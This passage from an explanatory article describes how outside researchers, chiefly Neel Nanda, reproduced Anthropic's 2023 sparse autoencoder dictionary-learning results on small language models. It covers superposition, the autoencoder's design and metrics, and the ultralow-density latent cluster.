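# Outside reproductions of sparse autoencoder dictionary learning on small language models, 2023–2024

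## Sparse autoencoders and what Anthropic reported in October 2023

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, hoping to break that activity into parts a person can understand. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. In October 2023 the AI company Anthropic reported that a sparse autoencoder had split the activity of a very small language model into thousands of parts, most of them with a recognisable meaning. One part responded to DNA sequences and another to Hebrew text.

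Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a tiny model they had trained for the purpose, so it was unclear whether the result would hold for other models. Neel Nanda, a researcher outside the company, soon retrained the method on a different one-layer model. Another group had been developing it in parallel on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and others later applied it to GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019. This work reproduced some of Anthropic's findings almost at once, but others varied a good deal with the details of training.

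### Neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or word fragments, and at each position produces a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector of numbers for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it.

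Within a layer, attention comes first and moves information from the positions of earlier tokens to the current one. The feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), comes next and processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The ReLU's outputs are the MLP activations, one per neuron. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

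Anthropic decomposed MLP activations, whereas most of the work on Pythia and GPT-2 small decomposed the residual stream, which is a somewhat different problem. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favours aligning meaningful quantities with individual neurons during training. This doesn't apply to the residual stream, because rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that touches it to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no special reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to be meaningful.

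Even in the MLP, most neurons do not correspond to a single concept. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older example is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Knowing that a polysemantic neuron is active tells a researcher very little about what the network is doing.

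The best-known explanation is superposition. In this literature, a feature is a property of the text or of the model's computation that the network represents, such as the text being in Arabic script. If each feature had its own neuron, a layer with 512 neurons could hold only 512 features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that networks represent more features than this by giving each one a direction in the space of activations (a particular pattern across many neurons) and letting the directions overlap slightly. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too.

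Whether a network benefits from storing overlapping features depends on how often those features occur together. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors tested this on networks small enough to inspect fully. They generated artificial inputs $x$ in which each entry stood for one feature, compressed them into fewer dimensions with a matrix $W$, and trained the network to recover them as $\text{ReLU}(W^TWx + b)$. With five features, two dimensions and dense inputs, in which most features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. As the inputs grew sparser, it began to store extra features that overlapped. A purely linear network never did this at any sparsity. The ReLU makes it possible because, with a slightly negative bias $b$, it can reduce small amounts of interference to zero.

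Superposition is only one explanation for the observation that neurons are polysemantic. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a network might store no more features than it has neurons, along orthogonal directions that do not align with the neurons.

Bricken and colleagues also tried to train models without superposition, and found that neurons could still be polysemantic. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which fixes the next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for the first two features, the model always guesses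 between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives better predictions, even without superposition. From this and their failed experiments, they concluded that changing the architecture would not make a language model's neurons fully monosemantic, and they turned to decomposing models after training.

### From overlapping directions to a dictionary

If the superposition hypothesis is roughly right, each vector of MLP activations is approximately a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list, and the task is to find that list. Bruno Olshausen and David Field worked on this problem in the 1990s to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. They called it sparse coding. It is also known as sparse dictionary learning, where the dictionary is the list of directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language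 Models* (2023), from the group that worked on Pythia, explicitly connects sparse coding to superposition. The argument is that features have to be sparse for superposition to be useful at all, and if they are sparse, a sparse combination of the right directions should reconstruct each activation vector.

The dictionary has to be overcomplete, meaning that it holds more directions than the activations have dimensions. With 512 neurons and 4,096 directions, finding how much of each direction a given vector contains means solving 512 equations in 4,096 unknowns, and in general infinitely many combinations reproduce the vector exactly. Requiring sparsity is the only way to single out a useful one. Finding the sparsest combination is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient method that always works.

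Bricken and colleagues tried several classical approximations and settled on a sparse autoencoder, a weaker algorithm than most of them. They chose it partly because it can train on billions of examples, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot access. An autoencoder is structured much like an MLP layer, so it should separate overlapping features about as well as the model does, but no better.

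The autoencoder has one wide hidden layer. Each hidden unit is a latent. (Bricken and colleagues, like many others, call latents "features", which blurs the difference between a unit that an autoencoder has learned and the property that people take it to represent.) For a vector $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ activations and an autoencoder with $m$ latents, the computation runs:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

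$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned vector $\mathbf{b}_d$, the pre-encoder bias, multiplies by an $m \times n$ matrix, adds a second bias and applies a ReLU, which yields the $m$ latent activations in $\mathbf{f}$. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies $\mathbf{f}$ by an $n \times m$ matrix whose columns are the dictionary directions, then adds $\mathbf{b}_d$ back. MLP activations that have passed through a ReLU are never negative, so the cloud of data does not centre on zero, and the pre-encoder bias absorbs the offset. Training then adjusts the weights and biases to make the following cost as small as possible, on average, over a large collection of activation vectors:

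$$\text{cost}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j$$

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The other term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most latents to zero on any given token. Without it, an autoencoder with more latents than inputs could pass its input straight through and reveal nothing. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. Training also keeps every dictionary direction at length one, since otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by halving an activation and doubling the length of its direction. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the elements of the vector but sum the penalty over latents, so the same $\lambda$ has a different effect in code that scales the two terms differently.

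An example with two dimensions and three latents shows the machinery at work. Take three dictionary directions of length one, spaced 120 degrees apart:

$$\mathbf{d}_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad \mathbf{d}_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \quad \mathbf{d}_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.866)$$

Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions as its rows, with $\mathbf{b}_e$ set to zero and $\mathbf{b}_d = (3, 1)$, and the input activation vector is $(5, 1)$. Subtracting $\mathbf{b}_d$ leaves $(2, 0)$. Multiplying by the encoder matrix gives $(2, -1, -1)$, where the negative entries are interference from overlapping directions. The ReLU sets them to zero, leaving $\mathbf{f} = (2, 0, 0)$. The decoder then computes $2\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{b}_d = (5, 1)$, which is exactly the input. The same works for the other two directions, so three features fit in two dimensions as long as they appear one at a time.

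The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every latent leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and the codes $(3, 1, 1)$ and $(7, 5, 5)$ rebuild the input just as well as $(2, 0, 0)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalties on these three codes are 0.5, 1.7 and 0.2, so the sparse code has the lowest loss. The penalty also makes training settle on an activation that is slightly too small, because lowering the active latent from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the squared error but takes 0.005 off the penalty.

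The encoder can fail when two features are active at once. For example, twice the first direction plus the second gives $(1.5, 0.866)$ after subtracting the bias. The encoder's matrix maps this to $(1.5, 0, -1.5)$, and the ReLU leaves $(1.5, 0, 0)$. The second feature is missing, the first is too weak, and the squared error is 0.75. The sparse code $(2, 1, 0)$ would reconstruct the input perfectly, but a single multiplication and a ReLU with these weights cannot produce it. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, directions can overlap far less than they do in this plane, and sparse features are rarely active together, so the method may work better there than this example suggests.

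*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the order of a dictionary's columns is arbitrary. Latent 7 in one dictionary therefore has no particular relation to latent 7 in another trained separately, and anyone comparing the two dictionaries has to match latents by what they do.

### How researchers measure a dictionary

L0 and density are two of the four quantities that recur throughout this literature. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token; in the first case of the example above, it would be 1. A latent's density is the fraction of tokens on which it has a nonzero activation. The densities in a dictionary add up to its L0, so 4,000 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand give an L0 of 4.

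A dead latent never activates on a large sample of text. The definition depends on the sample, since a latent that fires once in a billion tokens will look dead in a sample of a hundred million. Bricken and colleagues also found an ultralow-density cluster, a separate group of latents that fire extremely rarely, most of which have no clear meaning.

Loss recovered concerns the model under study. Squared error says how far the reconstruction lies from the original activations, but a small error in the wrong place might ruin the model's predictions and a large one elsewhere might do no harm. So researchers run the language model with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real activations and record its prediction loss. They then place that loss on a scale between the intact model and one whose MLP outputs they have replaced with zeros:

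$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zeroed}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{zeroed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

If the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 3.5 without the MLP, and 3.1 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder has recovered 80% of what the MLP contributed.

None of these numbers is enough to judge whether a dictionary is good. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure that could guide them as test loss guides ordinary machine learning, but did not find one. They tried a measure based on total information, but it did not track how interpretable the latents seemed. Instead, they inspected latents by hand, watched the distribution of densities, checked the reconstruction error, and tested ideas on toy problems where they knew the right answer. Anyone reproducing the work would therefore have no target number to show whether they had succeeded.

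### The one-layer model and run A/1

The October 2023 paper studied a very small transformer, with one attention block, one MLP block of 512 ReLU neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text that includes scientific papers, code and chat logs. This was a lot of training for such a small model, but they guessed that it might produce cleaner representations in superposition. They chose the Pile over Anthropic's own data to make the experiments easier to reproduce.

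Using a single-layer model had other advantages. A small model probably has fewer features, so dictionaries that take little compute to train might cover more of them. The MLP is also followed only by a rescaling step, which the researchers could approximate, and a final linear map to the logits. Each latent therefore has a nearly fixed effect on the output, making certain next tokens more likely and others less likely. "Towards Monosemanticity" calls these effects the latent's logit weights, which can be computed directly from the model's matrices.

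Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this convenience is also a limitation. If every latent's effect on the output is linear by construction, finding tidy linear directions is less surprising than it would be in the middle of a deep network, and the result may be less likely to carry over. The toy models of superposition also needed a nonlinear filter after the overlapping features to clean up interference, but in a one-layer model no ReLU comes after the MLP activations. The softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, could plausibly do some of that filtering. Bricken and colleagues pointed to the parallel work on multilayer transformers for reassurance about deeper models, so their argument relied partly on outside results from the start.

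They built the autoencoders' training set by running the model on 40 million passages and sampling 250 tokens from each, which gave 10 billion activation vectors. Each autoencoder trained on just over 8 billion of them, without repeats, in a million steps. They found that more data made latents subjectively "sharper". The dictionaries ranged from 512 latents, as many as there are neurons, to 131,072. The expansion factor, which is the number of latents divided by the number of activation dimensions, therefore ranged from 1 to 256.

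Most of the detailed analysis concerns one run, A/1, which has an expansion factor of 8 and 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 were dead on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 were of ultralow density, firing on less than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups before scoring, so the interpretability results describe only the remaining 3,636 latents, 89% of the dictionary. A reproduction with a larger share of dead or near-dead latents could match those results and still have a much less useful dictionary.

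### How interpretable the latents were

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement above any automatic measure. Their central evidence comes from one person, Adam Jermyn, an author of the paper, who scored a random set of latents and neurons without being told which was which. Earlier researchers, including Anthropic's own, had tended to look only at the examples that activate a unit most strongly. This can be misleading, because a polysemantic neuron can appear to respond to a single concept at its highest activations but respond to unrelated things at lower ones. The team therefore divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples uniformly from those. Jermyn first formed an overall interpretation of the unit and then scored individual intervals against it.

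The rubric gives each interval up to 14 points, with up to 3 for the annotator's confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the activating tokens fit it, 3 for how well the logit weights fit it, and 3 for how specific it is. Jermyn scored 412 intervals across 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means that Jermyn could not form even a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, but described that threshold as very subjective.

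Jermyn, the only annotator, had helped write the rubric. Hiding the labels gave limited protection against bias, because anyone who has seen a few neurons may recognize one that fires on a jumble of contexts. Still, it is hard to attribute a gap of 12 points on a 14-point scale to bias alone. The absolute scores are less certain, since a second annotator might well have given the typical latent a 9 rather than a 12. Scores also fell in the lower intervals, where activations agreed less well with the interpretation. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent at a slight angle to the true feature would produce exactly this pattern.

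To cover more latents, Anthropic's researchers used Claude, the company's own language model, with a method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had devised for neurons. They gave Claude 49 short examples of text with a latent's activations marked, and it wrote an explanation of what the latent responds to. In a new session, they gave it only the explanation and 60 new examples of nine tokens each, and it predicted the activation on every token. The score is the rank correlation between the 540 predictions and the true activations. Latents scored well above neurons, as Jermyn had also found.

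The choice of examples affects these scores a great deal. A typical latent fires on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so a random sample would contain almost no activations to predict. Bricken and colleagues instead drew half of the 60 examples from across the latent's activation range. They also tried reweighting the scores to match the true frequency of each kind of example. The scores of many latents then dropped to nearly zero, while those of neurons changed less. This is partly because almost all the weight falls on tokens where the latent doesn't fire, so even a low rate of false positives outweighs everything else. Still, the published scores measure how well an explanation accounts for a latent on a sample rich in its activations, and are weaker evidence of whether the explanation would pick out the right tokens in ordinary text.

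In a second task, which tested outputs, Claude used the explanation of a latent to judge whether particular tokens were plausible continuations after the latent fired. Half the candidates came from the latent's highest logit weights (excluding the top ten, which Claude had seen while writing the explanation), and half were random. Claude's accuracy averaged 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

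That gap is narrower than the one in the human scores, but the logit weight test is in one respect more informative about the model. An autoencoder trains only on activations, so it could in principle learn patterns in the text that the model never uses. Its training does not involve the logit weights, so when an explanation written largely from a latent's inputs also predicts the latent's effect on outputs, the agreement is evidence about the model. High activation scores, by contrast, could reflect patterns in the text alone. Bricken and colleagues had already seen signs of this problem in a control with shuffled weights, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later showed that high automated scores are not by themselves evidence of learned computation.

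### The Arabic-script latent

The paper's most thoroughly examined latent is number 3,450 in run A/1, which responds to text in Arabic script, whether the language is Arabic, Farsi or Urdu. It suits close study because Arabic characters occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, so a short program can estimate how likely any piece of text is to be in Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues compared that estimate with the latent's activations.

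Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, a share more than 600 times as large. That share rises with activation strength, from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation exceeds 5. Some of the shortfall from 100% arises because the program counts punctuation shared with other scripts as non-Arabic.

The latent also misses some Arabic. It doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", the definite article, and another latent fires in exactly those places. Many Arabic characters take up two tokens each, and the latent fires only on the second, while yet another latent fires on the first. Even so, its activations correlate at 0.74 with the program's estimate over 40 million tokens. Calling it "the Arabic-script latent" is a slight simplification, because several latents fire on Arabic script, although this one covers most of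 it.

Bricken and colleagues then subtracted the latent's contribution from the MLP activations, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. When they held the latent at its maximum and gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, it produced Arabic text instead of continuing to count as it normally would.

No single neuron responds to Arabic script as this latent does, so studying the model neuron by neuron would not have revealed that it tracks the script. Bricken and colleagues searched the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found Arabic script for only one neuron, in one of its 20 examples. The latent's direction is spread over many neurons, 27 of which have coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

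That last point may not hold for all models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a study of a much deeper network, reports many language-specific neurons, including several that respond to Arabic, though no single neuron controls the output language. In a layer of only 512 neurons, there is strong pressure for each neuron to represent several features, while a larger model may have enough neurons to dedicate some to something as common as a major script.

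The Arabic-script latent is also a favourable case by design. Bricken and colleagues say they picked it, along with latents for DNA, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits), because simple programs can recognise those kinds of text. They give the example of a latent for fantasy games, which they could not test this way because no short program recognises writing about them. The four case studies show that such latents exist, but the evidence for how common they are comes from the scores from Jermyn and Claude.

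### Claims a reproduction could test

Anthropic drew a confident conclusion. In Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary for general readers, the company wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science", and it went on to apply the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in May 2024. But the findings of October 2023 do not stand or fall together. A dictionary could consist entirely of readable latents and still miss most of what a layer does, or it could rebuild the layer almost perfectly out of latents that change with every random seed. Taken apart, the work of Bricken and colleagues contains at least these claims:

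- Most latents that fire with any regularity respond to one describable property of the text, and are much easier to interpret than neurons.
- Some of those properties are invisible to anyone who examines neurons one at a time.
- Suppressing a latent, or forcing it on, changes the model's predictions in the way its interpretation suggests.
- Reconstructions preserve most of the MLP's contribution to prediction: 79% for A/1 and 94.5% for a dictionary of 131,072 latents.
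- Larger dictionaries divide broad latents into narrower ones, a process called feature splitting. One base64 latent becomes three when the dictionary grows from 512 latents to 4,096.
- Two models that differ only in their random seed yield mostly similar latents.
- Certain training choices improve the dictionary, among them a pre-encoder bias, an encoder free to differ from the decoder, and resampling, which resets dead latents during training. Bricken and colleagues offered intuition and anecdotal evidence for these choices, without rigorous ablation experiments.

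## Retraining the experiment on another one-layer model

The first outside test appeared alongside the paper. Bricken and colleagues had discussed preliminary results with several outside researchers and invited them to comment. Neel Nanda responded by repeating the central experiment on a different one-layer model. The Anthropic paper includes a summary of his work at the end, and Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) gives the full account. He also released two trained autoencoders, some rough training code and a tutorial so that readers could check his latents, which some of them did.

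The replication was only partly independent. Nanda had co-written the 2021 paper on transformer circuits with several of the people behind the Anthropic study, commented on their draft, and taken their advice on training. But he used an open-source language model, different text and his own code. His results are good evidence that the findings don't depend on Anthropic's model or software, but weaker evidence that an outsider working only from the published paper would have succeeded.

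### How the two experiments differed

Nanda used a model called gelu-1l. Its neurons apply the GELU function, a smoothed version of the ReLU that lets slightly negative values through. The table compares his main run with A/1.

| | A/1 | Nanda's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron function | ReLU | GELU |
| Residual stream dimensions | 128 | 512 |
| MLP neurons | 512 | 2,048 |
| Language model's training text | 100 billion tokens of the Pile | 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code |
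| Latents | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Expansion factor | 8 | 8 |
| Activation vectors for autoencoder training | about 8 billion | 2 billion |
| Which latents get reset | those that have not fired in 12,500 steps | those firing on less than 1 token in 100,000 |
| How they get reset | aimed at badly reconstructed inputs | fresh random weights |

Nanda's dictionary had the same expansion factor as A/1 but far fewer training vectors per latent, about 122,000 compared with about two million. Rare latents need a lot of data because they learn only from the tokens on which they fire.

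The difference in resampling, shown in the last row of the table, also matters. Anthropic's method picks inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, favouring the worst. It points each dead latent's dictionary direction at one of these inputs, so that the latent can help reconstruct it, and gives the latent a short encoder vector in the same direction so that it fires only weakly at first. Nanda took what he called "the lazy route" and drew new random weights. Bricken and colleagues had also tried random re-initialisation, and report that their own scheme did better.

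Nanda's first few autoencoders failed because the L1 penalty was too high, which left almost every latent dead. The run he reports used an L1 coefficient of 0.003 and took about 12 hours on a single graphics card. He didn't have room to store and shuffle two billion activation vectors, so he kept a buffer of activations from 1.5 million prompts, drew training batches from it at random, and refilled it whenever it was half empty. This mostly followed the Anthropic team's advice not to put tokens from the same prompt in the same batch.

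He also disclosed a bug. Keeping every dictionary direction at length one requires removing the part of each update that points along the direction and then resetting the length. Nanda's code did only the first. An update at right angles to a vector still makes it slightly longer, so the lengths drifted. Longer directions reduce the L1 penalty on latents, and Nanda warned that the bug may have affected his other results. His measurements of where directions point do not depend on their length, so they avoid the most obvious distortion. His measurements of how often each latent fires could be less reliable, because the penalty directly affects firing frequency.

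### Interpretable latents, on a small sample

Nanda looked at the first eight latents outside the ultralow-density cluster and judged six of them interpretable. Since the order of latents is arbitrary, the first eight are as good as a random sample, but six out of eight is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 97%. Nanda also knew he was judging latents, followed no rubric and scored no neurons for comparison, and he says he didn't study the question rigorously. The check supports the claim that interpretable latents are common in this model. It can't show that they are as common as in A/1, or how much more often latents are interpretable than neurons.

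One of the latents responds to title case, as in headlines, and raises the probability of tokens that begin with a capital or continue a word. Another fires on a connective followed by a pronoun, as in "and I", and makes "'ll" more likely to come next. Two others respond to particular current tokens, one to "though" and the other to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark. Another fires on the token after "de", "se" or "le", especially "de".

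Bricken and colleagues also found title-case latents in the Anthropic dictionaries. The "and I" latent is more persuasive because its effect on the output makes sense given its input, since "and I'll" is a natural continuation. Single-token latents are weaker evidence because Anthropic's control model with shuffled weights produced many of them too.

Nanda's reconstructions preserved 92% of the MLP's contribution to prediction, so his dictionary reflected the model's behaviour as well as containing readable latents.

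### Most latents spread over many neurons

Anthropic's case studies had shown that a few chosen latents, such as the one for Arabic script, did not correspond to any single neuron. To measure this for every latent outside the ultralow-density cluster, Nanda squared the weights in each dictionary direction and calculated the share of the total from the neuron with the largest squared weight and the share from the next nine.

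About 3.9% of latents depended mainly on one neuron, which accounted for over 35% of the total, while the next nine added less than 10%. About 4.0% relied on a small group of neurons. In the remaining 92.1%, the top ten neurons together accounted for less than 35% of the total, and Nanda called these latents dense.

This surprised Nanda because only a few neurons fire strongly on any given input, so he had expected the autoencoder to learn individual neurons or small clusters. The result also makes it harder to understand how the model works out its answers. A neuron that responds to French is fairly easy to understand because it adds up evidence that the text is French and fires when the total passes a threshold. Nanda had no comparable account of what hundreds of neurons do when they represent one thing together.

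Latents that count as dense here vary widely in how concentrated their weights are. In a random direction in 2,048 dimensions, the ten largest neurons would hold roughly 5% of the total. A latent at 30% would be far more concentrated and still count as dense. Nanda's second measurement, the kurtosis of each latent's weights, captures this difference because it is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. A normal distribution scores zero on the usual scale, and an arbitrary rotation of the activation space would bring the weights close to normal. Almost all of the latents scored above zero, some far above it. Individual neurons therefore matter to these latents, even though most latents involve many neurons.

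There are two reasons to be careful with the 92% figure. First, Nanda could not rule out that the autoencoder had learned noisy versions of sparser directions, which would make latents look more spread out than the features behind them. Second, much of the MLP's activation space has no effect on the model. The next matrix maps the 2,048 neurons to a residual stream of only 512 dimensions, so it discards at least three quarters of the dimensions in which the activations can vary. Nanda found that a large part of each latent's weight lay in this discarded space, and A/1 has the same problem. He suggested training on the MLP's output after this matrix instead, which would also make the autoencoder four times smaller.

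Even so, the replication goes further than the original on this point. Nanda's count makes it likely that latents are normally spread over many neurons, at least in small models. He noticed that some interpretable latents were fairly dense, but did not check whether dense latents are as easy to interpret as the others.

### Detecting a feature and representing it

A latent's encoder direction detects a feature, and its decoder direction represents that feature. The group working on Pythia made the encoder the transpose of the decoder. Anthropic let the two differ, and Nanda did the same.

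The case for letting them differ comes from overlap. Take two features in a plane, represented by the directions

$$\mathbf{d}_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$$

Suppose only the second feature is present, with strength 1, so the activation vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$. A tied encoder measures the first feature by projecting onto $\mathbf{d}_1$, which gives 0.6 even though that feature is absent. An untied encoder could instead use $\mathbf{e}_1 = (1, -0.75)$, which gives $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$ when only the second feature is present and still gives exactly 1 when only the first is. The best direction for detecting the first feature therefore leans away from the second, although $\mathbf{d}_1$ is still the best direction for representing it.

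The two would coincide if all directions were at right angles, but superposition makes that impossible. A reader who examined Nanda's released weights found that ordinary dictionary directions overlap more than random ones would. The cosine similarity between pairs (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) had a variance of 0.002, about four times what chance would produce. Nanda suspected that numbers this small did not mean much, but they are consistent with the clustering of related latents that Bricken and colleagues saw in their own dictionaries.

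Nanda then compared the encoder and decoder directions of each ordinary latent. The median cosine similarity was 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Unrelated directions in 2,048 dimensions would almost always have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so the two are clearly connected but far from identical. The distribution seemed to have a second, smaller peak around 0.75, which he could not explain.

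Bricken and colleagues had noticed the same thing in the three base64 latents in A/1. Their dictionary directions are similar, but their encoder directions are further apart, which helps to keep the latents from being confused with one another. In Anthropic's data, the dot product of a healthy latent's encoder and decoder vectors was usually close to 1. This is consistent with Nanda's cosine similarity of 0.5, because a dot product also depends on the vectors' lengths. In the example above, $\mathbf{e}_1 \cdot \mathbf{d}_1$ is exactly 1 but the cosine similarity is 0.8, since $\mathbf{e}_1$ has length 1.25.

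This is decent but indirect evidence against tied weights. It shows that an autoencoder trained without the constraint does not learn tied weights. Measuring how much worse a tied dictionary is would require training both kinds on the same activations and comparing them. A 2025 recipe from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread keeps part of the idea by initializing the encoder as a scaled transpose of the decoder, then letting the two diverge during training.

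### The ultralow-density cluster

Nanda's dictionary differed most from A/1 in its share of useful latents. About 60% of its latents fell in the ultralow-density cluster, and none were completely dead. In A/1, 7% were ultralow-density and 4% were dead.

These percentages use different cutoffs. Nanda counted a latent as ultralow if it fired on less than one token in 10,000, while Anthropic's threshold for A/1 was one in a million. Nanda's threshold would have classified as ultralow many latents that Bricken and colleagues considered good, since the main group of good latents in one of their runs fires on about one token in 100,000. Anthropic's threshold would be equally misleading for Nanda's dictionary. By the end of training, most of his ultralow cluster fired on between one token in 30,000 and one in 10,000, so almost all of it would have counted as ordinary.

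The shape of the distribution is a better guide. A histogram of densities in Nanda's dictionary has two separate humps, and his threshold falls between them. Judged this way, the difference from A/1 is real, though its exact size is uncertain. Nanda's remaining 40% comes to about 6,500 latents, more than the 3,636 in A/1. But his model has four times as many neurons, so he got about three useful latents per neuron, compared with Anthropic's seven.

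Nanda could not interpret the latents in the cluster, and removing them all reduced the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%. Nearly all of them had almost the same encoder direction, with 97.5% having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average, and 95% of these supposedly rare latents fired together on one piece of text. Their decoder directions, however, had very little in common.

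He tried to work out what the shared direction represented. The texts that activated it most had no obvious theme, and small edits that preserved the meaning made the activation drop. The direction was not concentrated in a few neurons, and it did not match the average MLP activation or the main directions in which the activations vary. It did not promote any particular set of next tokens, apart from a slight association with tokens that begin with a space.

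Nanda then trained a second autoencoder with a different random seed, and its cluster pointed the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two clusters' averages. He took this as a sign that the direction was a real property of the transformer. Bricken and colleagues had said that the cluster looked like an artefact of training. The test with a second seed can't settle the matter, because both autoencoders learned from the same transformer and a systematic flaw in the training process would affect both in the same way.

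Nanda also tried to get rid of the cluster by training a new autoencoder whose weights he kept at right angles to the shared direction throughout training. It formed another ultralow-density cluster, whose latents also shared a direction, but a different one.

### A proposal that the latents were dying

A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that these latents were dying but not yet dead. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so the less often it fires, the more slowly it dies. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic that longer training killed more of the ultralow-density latents.

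The commenter supported this with Nanda's released weights. A useful latent should detect roughly the same thing it writes back, so its encoder and decoder vectors should be similar. In Anthropic's data, the dot product of the two vectors was close to 1 for healthy latents but varied widely around zero for the ultralow ones. Nanda's autoencoder had the same pattern.

The proposal also explains why the encoders might point in similar directions. For a latent to fire as little as possible, its direction $\mathbf{w}$ and bias $b$ must make the average of $\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$ very small. Geometrically, they must define a flat boundary with nearly all the data on one side. If one boundary does this better than the others, every dying latent will move towards it. There is no reason for the few inputs left on the other side to share a theme. If the best boundary is ruled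 out, the latents will move to another. The decoder is under no similar pressure to settle on one direction.

Nanda found this persuasive, although one piece of evidence did not fit well. The ultralow latents in Anthropic's run had large negative biases, as one would expect if training were pushing them not to activate, but those in Nanda's run did not.

### Where the shared direction comes from

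In an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024), Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan propose a cause for the ultralow-density latents. They found that these latents put almost all of their encoder weight on a small set of neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. Healthy latents put similar weight on these neurons but also have large weights elsewhere.

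The explanation depends on the pre-encoder bias $\mathbf{b}_d$, which the encoder subtracts from the activations. If neuron $i$ barely responds to anything, its activation hardly changes from token to token, so subtracting a fixed number leaves roughly the same remainder $c_i$. Any weight on that neuron then adds a constant to the latent's input, just as a bias would.

Suppose a latent has not found a useful direction. Whenever it fires, it makes the reconstruction worse or adds to the L1 penalty, and training pushes its activation down. In plain gradient descent, with $\eta$ as the step size and $g$ as the strength of the push, each such event changes the latent's weights $\mathbf{w}$ and its bias $b$ as follows:

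$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} - \eta g\,(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d), \qquad b \leftarrow b - \eta g$$

Among neurons whose activity varies, the latent fires mainly on inputs that resemble its weights, so subtracting those inputs shrinks the weights towards zero. A weakly active neuron contributes the same remainder $c_i$ every time, so the changes to its weight accumulate in one direction. After updates totalling $G$, the weight has moved by $-Gc_i$. Multiplied by the neuron's input $c_i$, this gives a contribution of $-Gc_i^2$, which is negative whatever the sign of $c_i$.

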